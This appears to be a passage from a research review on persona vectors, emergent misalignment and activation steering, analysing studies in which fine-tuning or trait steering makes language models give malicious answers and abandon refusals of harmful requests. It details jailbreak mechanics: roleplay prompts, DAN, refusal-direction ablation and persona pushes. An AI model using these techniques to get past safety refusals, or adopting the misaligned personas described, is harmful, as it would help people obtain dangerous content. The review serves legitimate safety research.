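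Chen and colleagues could also predict the change before training. They measured how much further a dataset's answers projected onto a persona vector than the answers the original model would have given. Datasets with a larger difference generally produced more of the trait. This worked on real conversations too, even after a language model had removed those that openly showed the trait. Chen and colleagues also prevented such shifts by adding the unwanted trait's vector during training.

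### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers containing insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

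In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and compared how active the features were before and after harmful fine-tuning. They steered with each of the 1,000 features whose activations had increased most, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

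The strongest feature was the "toxic persona". It activated on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that assign a persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. Both tests limited incoherent answers to 10%, so incoherence does not explain the results. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

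Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice can strengthen a malicious character because such a character would give that advice. That character also behaves badly in other situations, so the model does too. After training that rewarded bad answers, some reasoning models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

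The toxic feature also became noticeably more active before misaligned answers appeared in the tests. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, but misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

OpenAI later looked at the features that had become less active. In December 2025, its *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described one that was most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring it, with a push 0.4 times the typical activation length, reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every model tested, and incoherent answers also stayed below 1%. However, many of the features that restored good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when the researchers subtracted them from the original GPT-4o.

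### How strong is the evidence for a persona mechanism?

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in four open models as OpenAI had found in its own. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and assistant identity. One feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

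That feature was unusually strong. Only about a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues chose produced any emergent misalignment. In the three models where they ran a control, the chosen features had an average effect of between 2% and 5%. The control features, 50 per model picked at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most, averaged 0.2% or less. The effect therefore depended on what a feature meant, and not only on whether fine-tuning had changed it.

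Nadaf tested whether harmful fine-tuning needs the persona directions to make a model misaligned. Nadaf first used the "reckless" and "cautious" readings to find a group of directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. The directions from four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than expected by chance. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

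In the first result, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it is unclear whether the persona directions control only the spread of bad behaviour or are also needed to learn it. The experiment covers one model, but *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) also reports a persona direction that causes emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models, with results that depended on the fine-tuning method.

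### Can anyone predict how far a persona will spread?

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues studied how much a behaviour learned in one subject appears in another (*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, November 2026). They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic. For example, they trained a model on unsafe medical advice, then measured how often it gave unsafe advice about do-it-yourself repairs.

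The two rates followed a straight line after a probit transform. This replaces a percentage with a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The relationship is

probit(rate in the new subject) = α + β × probit(rate in the training subject)

For each pair of subjects, α sets the height of the line and β its slope. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.8, a model that gave unsafe answers to half the medical questions would be expected to give them to about 31% of the repair questions. If it gave unsafe answers to 84% of the medical questions, the expected share for repair would be about 62%.

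The models largely shared the same line for a given pair of subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the line's predictions by fitting it repeatedly, each time leaving out one model and then predicting that model's results. The predictions accounted for a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. Some cases were well off the line. When the researchers trained models on extreme-sports advice and tested them on medicine, OLMo had a slope of 0.16, while the others had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66.

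Changing the learning rate, the length of training or a common form of regularisation mostly moved a model along the same line, reducing the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it. Training only the last three layers changed the slope of the line. In the medical and repair example, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 for training only the first three, so less of the unsafe behaviour spread once a model had learned it well. The choice of layers made almost no difference to sycophancy, which appeared in new subjects about as often as in the training subject.

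The line predicts the spread of a persona, but only after someone has measured that pair of subjects in other models. It also relates one behaviour to another with no measurement of the activations in between. Mukherjee and colleagues did steer one model along an unsafe direction, and steering had the most effect at middle layers. Unlike with fine-tuning, the slope showed no consistent trend from early to late layers. The layers where steering works best therefore don't explain why later-layer training limits the spread.

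### How loose is the tether?

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models towards the assistant character but "only loosely tethers them to it". There is good evidence that a role prompt or an emotional conversation can easily move the models they studied away from that character. In other models, a few thousand training examples can change the default character, and safety training doesn't necessarily prevent this. Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on bad answers produced about as much misalignment in ordinary GPT-4o as in a version without safety training. When they used reinforcement learning on another OpenAI model, o3-mini, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one.

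Models that have moved away from the assistant persona also return to it easily. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen the role of an information broker involved in insider trading, which moved it away from the assistant persona and made it answer unethical questions. Requests for ordinary explanations gradually brought it back to the normal range, and it then refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. These results are more consistent with prompts and training readily selecting a character than with an assistant that keeps drifting once it has left its usual persona.

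A model also keeps some of the assistant's features when it plays another character. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE features in a small Gemma model when it answered as itself, played a role (a janitor, teacher, factory robot or dog) or wrote a story. At three depths, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the roles, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. Some of the shared features carried assistant habits into the role, so distance along the Assistant Axis doesn't mean the assistant is gone.

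But Danilov and colleagues also found features for a more immersed, theatrical writing style, and these sometimes became active when a user expressed strong emotion to the default assistant. Gemma shifted into this style at once, while a Llama model did so over several turns. These results, obtained with a different method, support Lu and colleagues' finding about emotional conversations.

If a model leaves its assistant persona easily, the danger depends partly on which character it adopts. A model that becomes a bard on request, for example, is following its instructions. The angel and demon results suggest that harm depends on the new character as well as on leaving the old one, and so does the finding that assistant features could restore good behaviour but could not cause much bad behaviour.

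The three models Lu and colleagues tested either had no reasoning training or ran with reasoning turned off, and the users in the conversations were simulated. Lu and colleagues don't claim that their results apply to the largest commercial models. Ding and colleagues' September 2026 tests suggest that newer models differ greatly. After real coding sessions, Claude Opus 5 became 1.20 points less assistant-like on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. These scores measure tone and stated preferences, so they don't show which model is most likely to give a harmful answer.

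## Do safety-trained models keep refusing when pushed along persona directions?

A model can take on another character and still refuse harmful requests, so several groups have measured refusal directly while steering. In one large test, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to most harmful requests when researchers steered it towards a personality. Two larger models in the same test, from the Gemma and Qwen families, refused about as often as they did without steering, but the steering applied to them may have been too weak to have any effect.

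### The same personas, prompted and steered

*Persona Non Grata*, from April 2026, reports that test. Li and colleagues built 25 personas from the Big Five traits. Ten have a single trait set high or low and the rest average. Another ten combine traits, such as a "conscientious cooperator" who is high in conscientiousness and agreeableness. Four are based on the Dark Triad, psychologists' name for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The last is a neutral baseline, with every trait average.

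Li and colleagues gave models these personas in three ways. A system prompt described the character in about 50 words, such as "organized, thorough, efficient". A few-shot prompt added five sample exchanges in which the assistant discussed everyday subjects in character. For steering, they made a vector for each trait from 200 matched pairs of sentences and added it at eight layers and every token. Each vector had a length of 1, and the steering coefficient α was 1.0 for all four standard models.

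Li and colleagues then gave the models about 380 harmful requests and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for the neutral baseline, which they set by system prompt, and for the other 24 personas.

| Model | Neutral baseline | System prompt, mean | Steering, mean | Steering, lowest to highest persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 61.8% | 8.7–81.8% |
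| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 10.8% | 9.5–11.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 9.4% | 1.3–44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 3.5% | 1.5–5.2% |

System prompts made all four models less safe, and much the same personas were dangerous in each, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96 between models. Low conscientiousness, which the prompt described with words such as "careless" and "impulsive", was always among the two worst single-trait personas. Steering affected each model very differently. The study's main practical point is that testing Llama only with prompts would have missed its largest weakness.

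Few-shot prompts were safer than system prompts on average, especially for Llama (5.9%) and Gemma (2.8%). The sample exchanges probably account for some of this, since neutral examples with no persona description gave Llama an attack success rate of 2.8%, slightly below its baseline.

### The conscientious cooperator

When Li and colleagues used a system prompt to give Llama the conscientious cooperator persona, its attack success rate (ASR) was 3.7%, among the lowest of any persona. When they instead steered the model towards the same two traits, the ASR was 81.8%, the highest of any persona. This effect, which they call the prosocial persona paradox, appeared in all eight subject areas. The ASR rose from 4% to 100% for requests about violence, and reached 54% in the least affected area, ethics and manipulation.

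One request asked how to plagiarise without getting caught. The model prompted to be a cooperator declined, but the model steered toward that persona called plagiarism "a vital aspect of academic and professional work" and began a numbered list of strategies. The pattern reversed for low conscientiousness, where the prompted model gave some hesitant tips and the steered model said it was not supposed to help.

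The single-trait personas show how far this pattern extends in Llama:

| Trait | High: prompted | High: steered | Low: prompted | Low: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 10.5% | 81.0% | 10.8% | 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | 5.4% | 77.2% | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | 5.6% | 48.0% | 20.9% | 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | 2.7% | 72.3% | 11.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | 31.3% | 8.7% | 5.9% | 62.5% |

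For every trait, steering in either direction raised the ASR above the 3.3% baseline. Steering towards high openness, for example, raised it to 81.0%, and steering towards low openness raised it to 40.7%. If a trait's direction simply encoded willingness to comply, steering one of the two ways should have left the ASR near 3% or lower. The trait and its sign clearly affect the size of the rise, but some of the rise may come from any hard push on the activations. The study did not measure that part by steering with a random vector of the same length.

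Li and colleagues also report that the whole danger ranking inverts in Llama, so that personas that are safe when prompted become dangerous when steered. The evidence for this is weaker than for the cooperator. Across the 24 personas, the rank correlation between danger under prompting and under steering was −0.37 (p = 0.07), meaning a relationship this strong would appear by chance about 7% of the time if there were no real one. An ordinary correlation, which gives more weight to extreme values, was −0.49 (p = 0.015). Much of the pattern comes from two personas, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism. Without them, the rank correlation recalculated from the published rates is about −0.21. Gemma showed no inversion, with a rank correlation of +0.24.

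### What the controls establish

An obvious objection is that steering was just a stronger intervention than prompting. Li and colleagues ran two experiments on Llama to address it.

As the steering strength α increased from 0.25 to 1.0 and then 2.0, the average attack success rate across five personas rose from 11.3% to 54.8% and then 70.2%. At 0.25, steering was less dangerous overall than system prompts. The conscientious cooperator was no safer than the low-conscientiousness persona at any strength tested, so the order of these two personas does not depend on strong steering.

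The experiment is less convincing as evidence of a general inversion. Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.90 (p = 0.037) at the two lowest strengths. With only five personas, 10 of the 120 possible orderings give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so the exact p-value is 0.083. The five also include the personas with the two highest and two lowest ASRs in the full steering test, so they were likely to show a stronger contrast than the other 19.

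The second experiment tried to match prompting and steering by how much personality they produced. Llama answered 50 harmless questions under each method, and a Qwen model rated the answers on the Big Five traits from −2 to 2. Across three personas, steering at α = 1.0 came closest to the prompted personality, with an average gap of 0.22 points. The cooperator persona had an attack success rate of 3.8% when prompted and 81.8% when steered at that strength.

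That match was weakest for the cooperator, the persona that matters most. Its gap was 0.41 at α = 1.0, and α = 0.75 would have reduced it to 0.33. The mismatch is unlikely to explain a difference of 78 percentage points. A deeper limit is that two methods can make a model sound equally conscientious while affecting the rest of its activations very differently. The calibration shows that steering didn't wildly exaggerate the visible personality, but it can't show that steering changed only the personality.

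In the few-shot control, Li and colleagues filled all 25 persona slots with neutral examples, so every slot should have had about the same ASR. But the ASR was 9.1% for the low-conscientiousness slot and 0.6% for the cooperator's slot. The researchers suggest that neutral examples still carry signals of personality, in which case the control was not entirely free of personas.

The controls are good evidence that steering Llama towards conscientiousness and agreeableness weakens refusal, and that prompting it towards the same traits does not. They were all run on Llama, so they do not help to interpret the results for Gemma and Qwen3.5.

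### Were the pushes on Gemma and Qwen3.5 strong enough?

Li and colleagues found that steering hardly changed the attack success rate (ASR) of Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3.5-27B, whichever persona they used. They suggest that these models' safety mechanisms are "robust to geometric persona perturbation".

The baselines suggest a simpler possibility, that the steering was too weak to change the models' behaviour. Gemma's average ASR was 10.8% under steering and 10.7% with the neutral prompt. Its safest and least safe steered personas differed by 2.2 percentage points, or about eight requests out of 380. In Qwen3.5-27B, the steered average was slightly below the neutral baseline. A safety mechanism that withstands a strong push could also produce these results.

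The push may well be weak in Gemma, because its activations are probably thousands of units long, compared with about nine in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. Eight unit-length pushes for a single trait add up to a length of at most 8, which could be almost as long as Llama's activation but would be well under 1% of the length of Gemma's.

Steering strength greatly affects ASR in Llama, where reducing α to a quarter of its usual value lowered the average ASR for five personas from 54.8% to 11.3%. If the push on Gemma was hundreds of times weaker relative to its activations, an unchanged ASR is weak evidence about Gemma's safety training.

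The same problem may affect the comparison within the Qwen3.5 family. Steering raised the ASR in the 9-billion-parameter model but not in the 27-billion one, which Li and colleagues interpret as an interaction between scale and method. According to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, larger models have longer activations. A fixed α would then give the larger model a weaker push relative to the length of its activations. Li and colleagues do not report activation lengths for either Qwen model, so the size of this difference is unknown.

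They also raised α to 4.0 for two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models to make the effects measurable, but kept it at 1.0 for the two 27-billion-parameter models.

The experiment also pushed the models at different depths, which matching the strengths would not have corrected. In Llama, the pushes covered eight neighbouring layers, from a quarter to almost half of the way through. The paper describes the same range for the other models, but its formula for choosing layers gives different ranges. For Gemma, the formula selects layers about three apart, from 20 to 42 of 62, and for Qwen3.5-27B it selects layers 16 to 44 of 64.

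Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.70 between Gemma's and Llama's personas under steering, but recalculating it from the two published tables of individual personas gives about 0.23, which could easily occur by chance with 24 personas. A true value of 0.70 would also fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that the danger of steering differs sharply between models. The discrepancy matters because a correlation of 0.70 would suggest that the push on Gemma was not simply too weak. If steering had no effect on Gemma, there would be no reason to expect its personas to come out in the same order as Llama's.

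By contrast, steering clearly affected Qwen3.5-9B, which kept refusing under most of the pushes but not under a few particular combinations of traits. A persona high in conscientiousness and extraversion but low in agreeableness had an ASR of 44.5% when steered, compared with 10.0% when prompted. The conscientious cooperator reached 23.5%. A longer push did not always produce a higher ASR. Adding low neuroticism to the cooperator's two traits makes the push about a quarter longer, judging by the average similarities between the trait vectors, but the ASR was then only 1.3%.

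Another experiment shows that steering can weaken refusal in Gemma-3-27B. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had the model repeatedly choose between two tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict its preferences from its activations. They used the probe's weights as a steering vector and scaled each push to a fraction of the average activation length.

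Steering along this direction overrode the model's refusals of harmful requests. When the prompt gave the model an evil persona, a 3% push appeared to make its answers to open-ended prompts more evil. In a separate test, steering towards one task and away from another by 6% raised the model's chance of choosing the favoured task from about 50% to 99%. Steering by the same amount in random directions had no effect.

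Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma along a preference direction rather than a personality trait, so they have not shown that steering it towards conscientiousness would weaken its refusals. But its refusals can fail under steering, and the pushes of 3% and 6% that changed its behaviour in the other tests were probably several times larger than any single-trait push in *Persona Non Grata*. The claim that Gemma withstands persona steering therefore remains untested. A test would repeat the persona experiment at several relative strengths and check at each one that the model's personality had changed.

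### Two reasoning models

A reasoning model generates its reasoning before its answer, which gives it a chance to detect a harmful request. Li and colleagues tested ten of their personas on two such models from the Qwen family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B. With system prompts, the average attack success rates were 21.5% and 23.3%, so reasoning did not prevent personas from weakening refusal. With few-shot prompts, the averages fell to 14.3% and 7.3%.

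The models differed more under steering. In the DeepSeek model, the conscientious cooperator again had the highest ASR, at 60.0%, compared with 25.6% for the Dark Triad composite and only 9.4% for the low-conscientiousness persona. QwQ averaged 9.3%, with little difference between personas.

Steering did not raise the average ASR above the neutral persona's in either model. The neutral persona had an ASR of 9.4% in QwQ. In the DeepSeek model it had 28.8%, compared with an average of 21.7% for the steered personas. Li and colleagues attribute the high DeepSeek baseline to the larger coefficient, but under their formula the neutral persona, which has no high or low traits, receives no push whatever the value of α. The 28.8% may therefore be the model's ordinary ASR in this test. If so, steering lowered the model's ASR on average but raised it sharply for the cooperator persona.

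Li and colleagues repeated part of the DeepSeek experiment at α = 1.0. The cooperator had an ASR of 51.2% and low conscientiousness had 33.8%, the same order as at α = 4.0. Each figure comes from only 80 responses. The results are also hard to compare with those at 4.0 because the smaller test covered only four of the eight subject areas, including the two where models were usually least safe. At 4.0, the ASR for low conscientiousness was only 9.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that the stronger push disrupted the output, but the change of subjects may also explain part of the drop.

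Relative strength is a less plausible explanation for the difference between these two models, since they are the same size and come from the same family. Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' written reasoning. The DeepSeek model reasoned at greater length but was no safer when prompted. QwQ's reasoning more often contained phrases about following policy or correcting an earlier inclination to comply. Li and colleagues counted these phrases by automated pattern matching. With only two models, many other differences could explain the result.

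### Does an unsafe label mean that the model helped?

Most of these figures depend on Llama Guard, which can mark a response unsafe even when it contains little useful information. Li and colleagues acknowledge this for the Dark Triad composite in Llama, where some steered answers were incoherent but still contained fragments of harmful content. They found the cooperator's unsafe answers coherent and on topic, but they read examples and did not score every response for coherence.

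Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered two models towards a "compliant" character and gave them 313 harmful requests. They sorted the responses into refusals, compliance and degenerate output, which included incoherent text and answers that only partly leaked harmful information. They also compared two automated measures, Llama Guard and a classifier from StrongREJECT, which is a test designed to distinguish useful harmful answers from empty ones.

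| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | Llama-3.1-8B, steered | Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | Qwen2.5-7B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 97.4% | 1.6% | 69.0% | 31.9% |
| Compliance | 1.0% | 42.2% | 5.1% | 30.0% |
| Degenerate output | 1.6% | 56.2% | 25.9% | 38.0% |
| Unsafe according to Llama Guard | 1.0% | 41.9% | 4.8% | 33.5% |
| Harmful according to StrongREJECT | 1.3% | 7.0% | 4.4% | 20.7% |

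Refusal almost disappeared in Llama, but more than half of its responses were degenerate. Llama Guard's rate for the same responses was six times StrongREJECT's. The gap was even wider in a follow-up where Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction at an earlier layer. Llama Guard marked 98.1% of those responses unsafe, but their average score for leaking harmful information was 0.01, lower than the unsteered model's 0.05.

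This result makes Llama's 61.8% in *Persona Non Grata* difficult to interpret. The figure is strong evidence that steering stopped the model from responding safely, but weaker evidence that the model gave useful help with most of the requests. Llama Guard matched the majority of three automated judges 90.5% of the time in that study, but the check covered only whether responses were safe, not how useful the unsafe ones were.

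A "compliant" persona is also close to the behaviour being tested, since one of the questions used to build the vector asked for detailed information with no warnings or caveats. Reduced refusal is therefore less surprising along that direction than along the conscientiousness direction.

### Does safety training make some traits harder to induce?

Safety training might also prevent the model from taking on an undesirable trait in the first place. Feng, Zhao and colleagues reported evidence for this in *PERSONA* (February 2026). They made vectors for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait in Qwen2.5-7B, steered the model with them, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate its answers from 0 to 100.

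When Feng and colleagues steered models at a strength of α = 1.0, the carelessness score rose from 2.8 to 83.8. The score for self-interest, their label for low agreeableness, rose only from 7.7 to 12.6, and reached just 20.8 at α = 2.0. Dependability also barely changed, but it started at 93.5 and had little room to rise. Feng and colleagues conclude that safety training protects against pushes toward self-interest but leaves models vulnerable to pushes toward traits such as carelessness.

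The most direct test would compare a safety-trained model with a version that has no safety training. Feng and colleagues do not make this comparison, and every model they list is instruction-tuned. Without the comparison, a small rise in self-interest could have several causes, including a poor vector. If the model seldom acts selfishly when prompted to, the two sets of examples will differ little and the resulting vector may be short or imprecise. The steering result would then reflect the difficulty of collecting selfish examples.

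Other results in the same paper also complicate the conclusion. Feng and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B towards the same end of agreeableness, labelled "antagonistic" there, and it scored 4.75 out of 5, the same score as with a single-adjective prompt. They take the steering score as a sign that their method can overcome the constraints of safety training. The trait was therefore easy to induce in one safety-trained model and hard in another, although the tests used different questions and judges.

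Human ratings do not clearly reproduce the contrast between self-interest and carelessness. Three experts rated 20 answers for each trait, spread evenly across four steering strengths from −1.0 to 2.0. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 2.38 for self-interest and 2.22 for carelessness. These averages don't show how the ratings changed with steering strength, and the questions differed from those in the main test. Still, if carelessness rose to 84 and 96 out of 100 at the two positive strengths while self-interest stayed below 21, the average human rating should have been clearly higher for carelessness.

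The choice of layer also matters. Carelessness reached 84.4 when Feng and colleagues steered at layer 20, but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. Self-interest stayed at or below 10.7 at all five layers they tried, which is some evidence that it is hard to induce in this model. But a trait can look resistant at most layers and still change dramatically at another, as carelessness did.

Feng and colleagues also measured refusal on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack success rate was 25.3%. Across the ten vectors, it ranged from 20.5% to 29.8%. Steering towards inventiveness raised it the most, by 4.5 percentage points. Steering towards carelessness raised it by 3.8 points, or about 20 requests. Steering towards nervousness lowered it by 4.2 points, and steering towards a preference for routine lowered it by 4.8.

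This is better evidence of robust refusal than the Gemma result, because the same push had a large, measured effect on personality. The model became extremely careless but refused nearly as often as before. However, it had already given unsafe responses to a quarter of the requests before the push, and Feng and colleagues report the ASR only at α = 1.0. The result shows that refusal can persist through a large personality change in one model at one strength.

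They also describe a trait's resistance to steering as directly correlated with its effect on safety. Their published scores give a correlation of about 0.40 between the rise in a trait and the change in ASR across the ten vectors, but it is close to zero without the carelessness vector. Nervousness rose by 32.6 points while the ASR fell, so a trait that is easy to induce is not necessarily dangerous.

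In the two personality studies, steering towards openness was the most dangerous single-trait push in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and steering towards neuroticism was among the safest. The results for conscientiousness conflict. In Llama, high conscientiousness was far more dangerous than low, while in Qwen, steering towards carelessness raised the ASR and steering towards dependability lowered it slightly. Qwen's dependability was already near its maximum, so that test could show little about the effect of increasing it. The conflict is still a reason not to treat the conscientious cooperator as a general weakness of safety-trained models.

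### Pushing away from the assistant

The Assistant Axis allows a broader test, because steering along it can move a model away from its default character without moving it towards one chosen trait. Lu and colleagues steered their three models along the axis while giving them jailbreaks that assigned a harmful persona, using 1,100 combinations of persona and question across 44 kinds of harm. They scaled each push to activation length, which avoids the main problem with the comparison between Llama and Gemma in *Persona Non Grata*.

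Steering away from the assistant slightly raised the share of harmful responses. Stronger pushes degraded the output. Another language model labeled the responses as harmful or not, and its labels matched a person's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

Steering had limited room to increase harmful responses, because the jailbreaks already succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time without it, depending on the model. The published test therefore can't distinguish a weak steering effect from a stronger one that had few refusals left to change. When Lu and colleagues asked the harmful questions without a jailbreak, only 0.5% to 4.5% of the responses were harmful. Steering away from the assistant in that setting would show much more clearly how well refusal survives the loss of the default character.

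## Why would a persona push weaken refusal?

Steering towards a personality trait could have weakened Llama's refusals in three ways. The trait's vector may point partly against the model's refusal direction, so that adding it reduces refusal (overlap). The persona may leave the refusal signal in place but stop it from affecting the answer (gating). Or the push may change how the model represents its user, so that it processes a harmful request as harmless. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how models represent refusal.

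### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and a single direction seemed to be enough to control refusal in each. They computed the difference between a model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and for each token between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They then kept the one vector that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts.

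Arditi and colleagues gave models 100 harmful instructions, and without intervention the models refused nearly all of them. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from every activation, refusal rates fell sharply and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. One Gemma model, for example, was asked for three health benefits of yoga and replied that the information could be dangerous.

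The researchers also made the removal permanent by editing the weights. On HarmBench, the edited Llama 2 7B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 79.9% with no system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. A prompt could therefore still produce a good deal of safe behaviour in Llama 2 without the refusal direction. The edited Qwen 7B had about the same ASR with or without a system prompt.

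Later work found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) trained sets of perpendicular vectors so that any mixture of them in positive amounts would control refusal. The region these mixtures fill is called a cone, and cones of up to five dimensions worked in every model tested. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) instead removed refusal directions one at a time and found 22. For some categories of harmful request, more of these directions had to be suppressed before the model stopped refusing. The two counts are compatible, since the number of directions depends on the method used to find them.

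In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) made separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information, and of requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Adding any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

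Removing the direction for safety refusals, by contrast, largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, but they still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A persona vector could therefore be almost perpendicular to the refusal direction a researcher measures and still overlap with another refusal direction.

### Recognising harm without refusing

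A model can also represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that models encode harmfulness at the tokens of the instruction and refusal at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks weakened refusal without changing the model's judgement of harmfulness. *HARC* (2026) found the same pattern with DAN, a jailbreak that gives the model an unrestricted persona. DAN weakened the refusal signal as the model processed the prompt but left the harmfulness signal unchanged. PAIR, an automated attack, instead lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal was active.

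The most detailed evidence on roleplay comes from Chowdhury, Chang and Li's *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026). They wrote a harmless request to match each harmful one in topic and form, then put both into four roleplay prompts, such as a military intelligence exercise. Average refusal rates, which ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% across four models and two sets of requests, fell to 10.4% or less with the roleplay.

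Chowdhury and colleagues measured the difference between each model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, with and without the roleplay. They then calculated how much of the original difference survived the roleplay, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. In three models, when the roleplay overturned a refusal, 0.75 to 0.80 survived at the tokens of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that open the answer. When the model refused despite the roleplay, 0.26 to 0.30 survived at the opening tokens. So when the roleplay worked, the activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but little of that difference was present where the answer began.

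Of the three parts of the roleplay prompts, the persona raised harmful compliance the least. Averaged over the four models, adding a persona to a prompt that already had a scenario and output instructions raised it by 12.4 percentage points. Adding the scenario to the output instructions raised it by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. These are effects of prompts, so they don't show that a steering vector works the same way.

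### Overlap with the refusal direction

The overlap account follows from vector addition. A push of length α with cosine similarity c to the refusal direction changes the activation's component along that direction by αc. For example, a push of length 1 with a cosine similarity of −0.2 lowers the refusal component by 0.2.

Li and colleagues measured these cosines in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering towards conscientiousness and agreeableness had been so dangerous. Across layers 8 to 24, conscientiousness had an average cosine of −0.16 with refusal, the most negative of the five traits, and reached −0.22 at layer 12. Neuroticism was the only trait with a positive average, at +0.08, which fits the finding that steering towards high neuroticism was the safest push.

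The comparison is fairer at layers 8 to 15, where the researchers applied the pushes. The table gives averages over those layers, calculated from the published figures, beside the ASRs for steering towards the high and low ends of each trait.

| Trait | Average cosine with refusal | Average ASR of the two ends | High end minus low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.12 | 60.9% | +40.3 points |
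| Conscientiousness | −0.17 | 53.4% | +47.7 points |
| Extraversion | −0.06 | 55.3% | −14.5 points |
| Agreeableness | −0.16 | 58.8% | +27.0 points |
| Neuroticism | +0.07 | 35.6% | −53.8 points |

For every trait except extraversion, overlap correctly predicts which end is worse. Ranking the ten single-trait pushes by how far they point away from refusal gives a rank correlation with ASR of about 0.86. But conscientiousness doesn't stand out at these layers, because agreeableness opposes refusal almost as much.

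The account fails to predict how high the ASRs are. Steering towards the low end of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion or agreeableness moves the activation towards refusal, yet all four pushes raised the ASR far above the 3.3% baseline. Even if the relationship between the refusal component and the model's behaviour were S-shaped, a push towards refusal should not make refusal rarer. The ten pushes come in opposite pairs, so their overlaps with refusal cancel out, yet their average ASR was 52.8%. Most of the rise above the baseline therefore did not depend on the sign of the overlap.

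Combinations of traits are an even harder test of the overlap explanation. The "calm authority" persona is high in conscientiousness and agreeableness and low in neuroticism. The "volatile aggressor" is the exact reverse, so steering towards the two personas adds exactly opposite vectors. By the averages in the table, the first lowers the refusal component by 0.40 at each steered layer and the second raises it by 0.40, but their ASRs were almost the same, at 69.3% and 70.8%. The conscientious cooperator, at 81.8%, also has an exact opposite, the "reckless antagonist", which reached 73.0%. Across the 14 combination personas, the correlation between overlap and ASR is only about −0.1.

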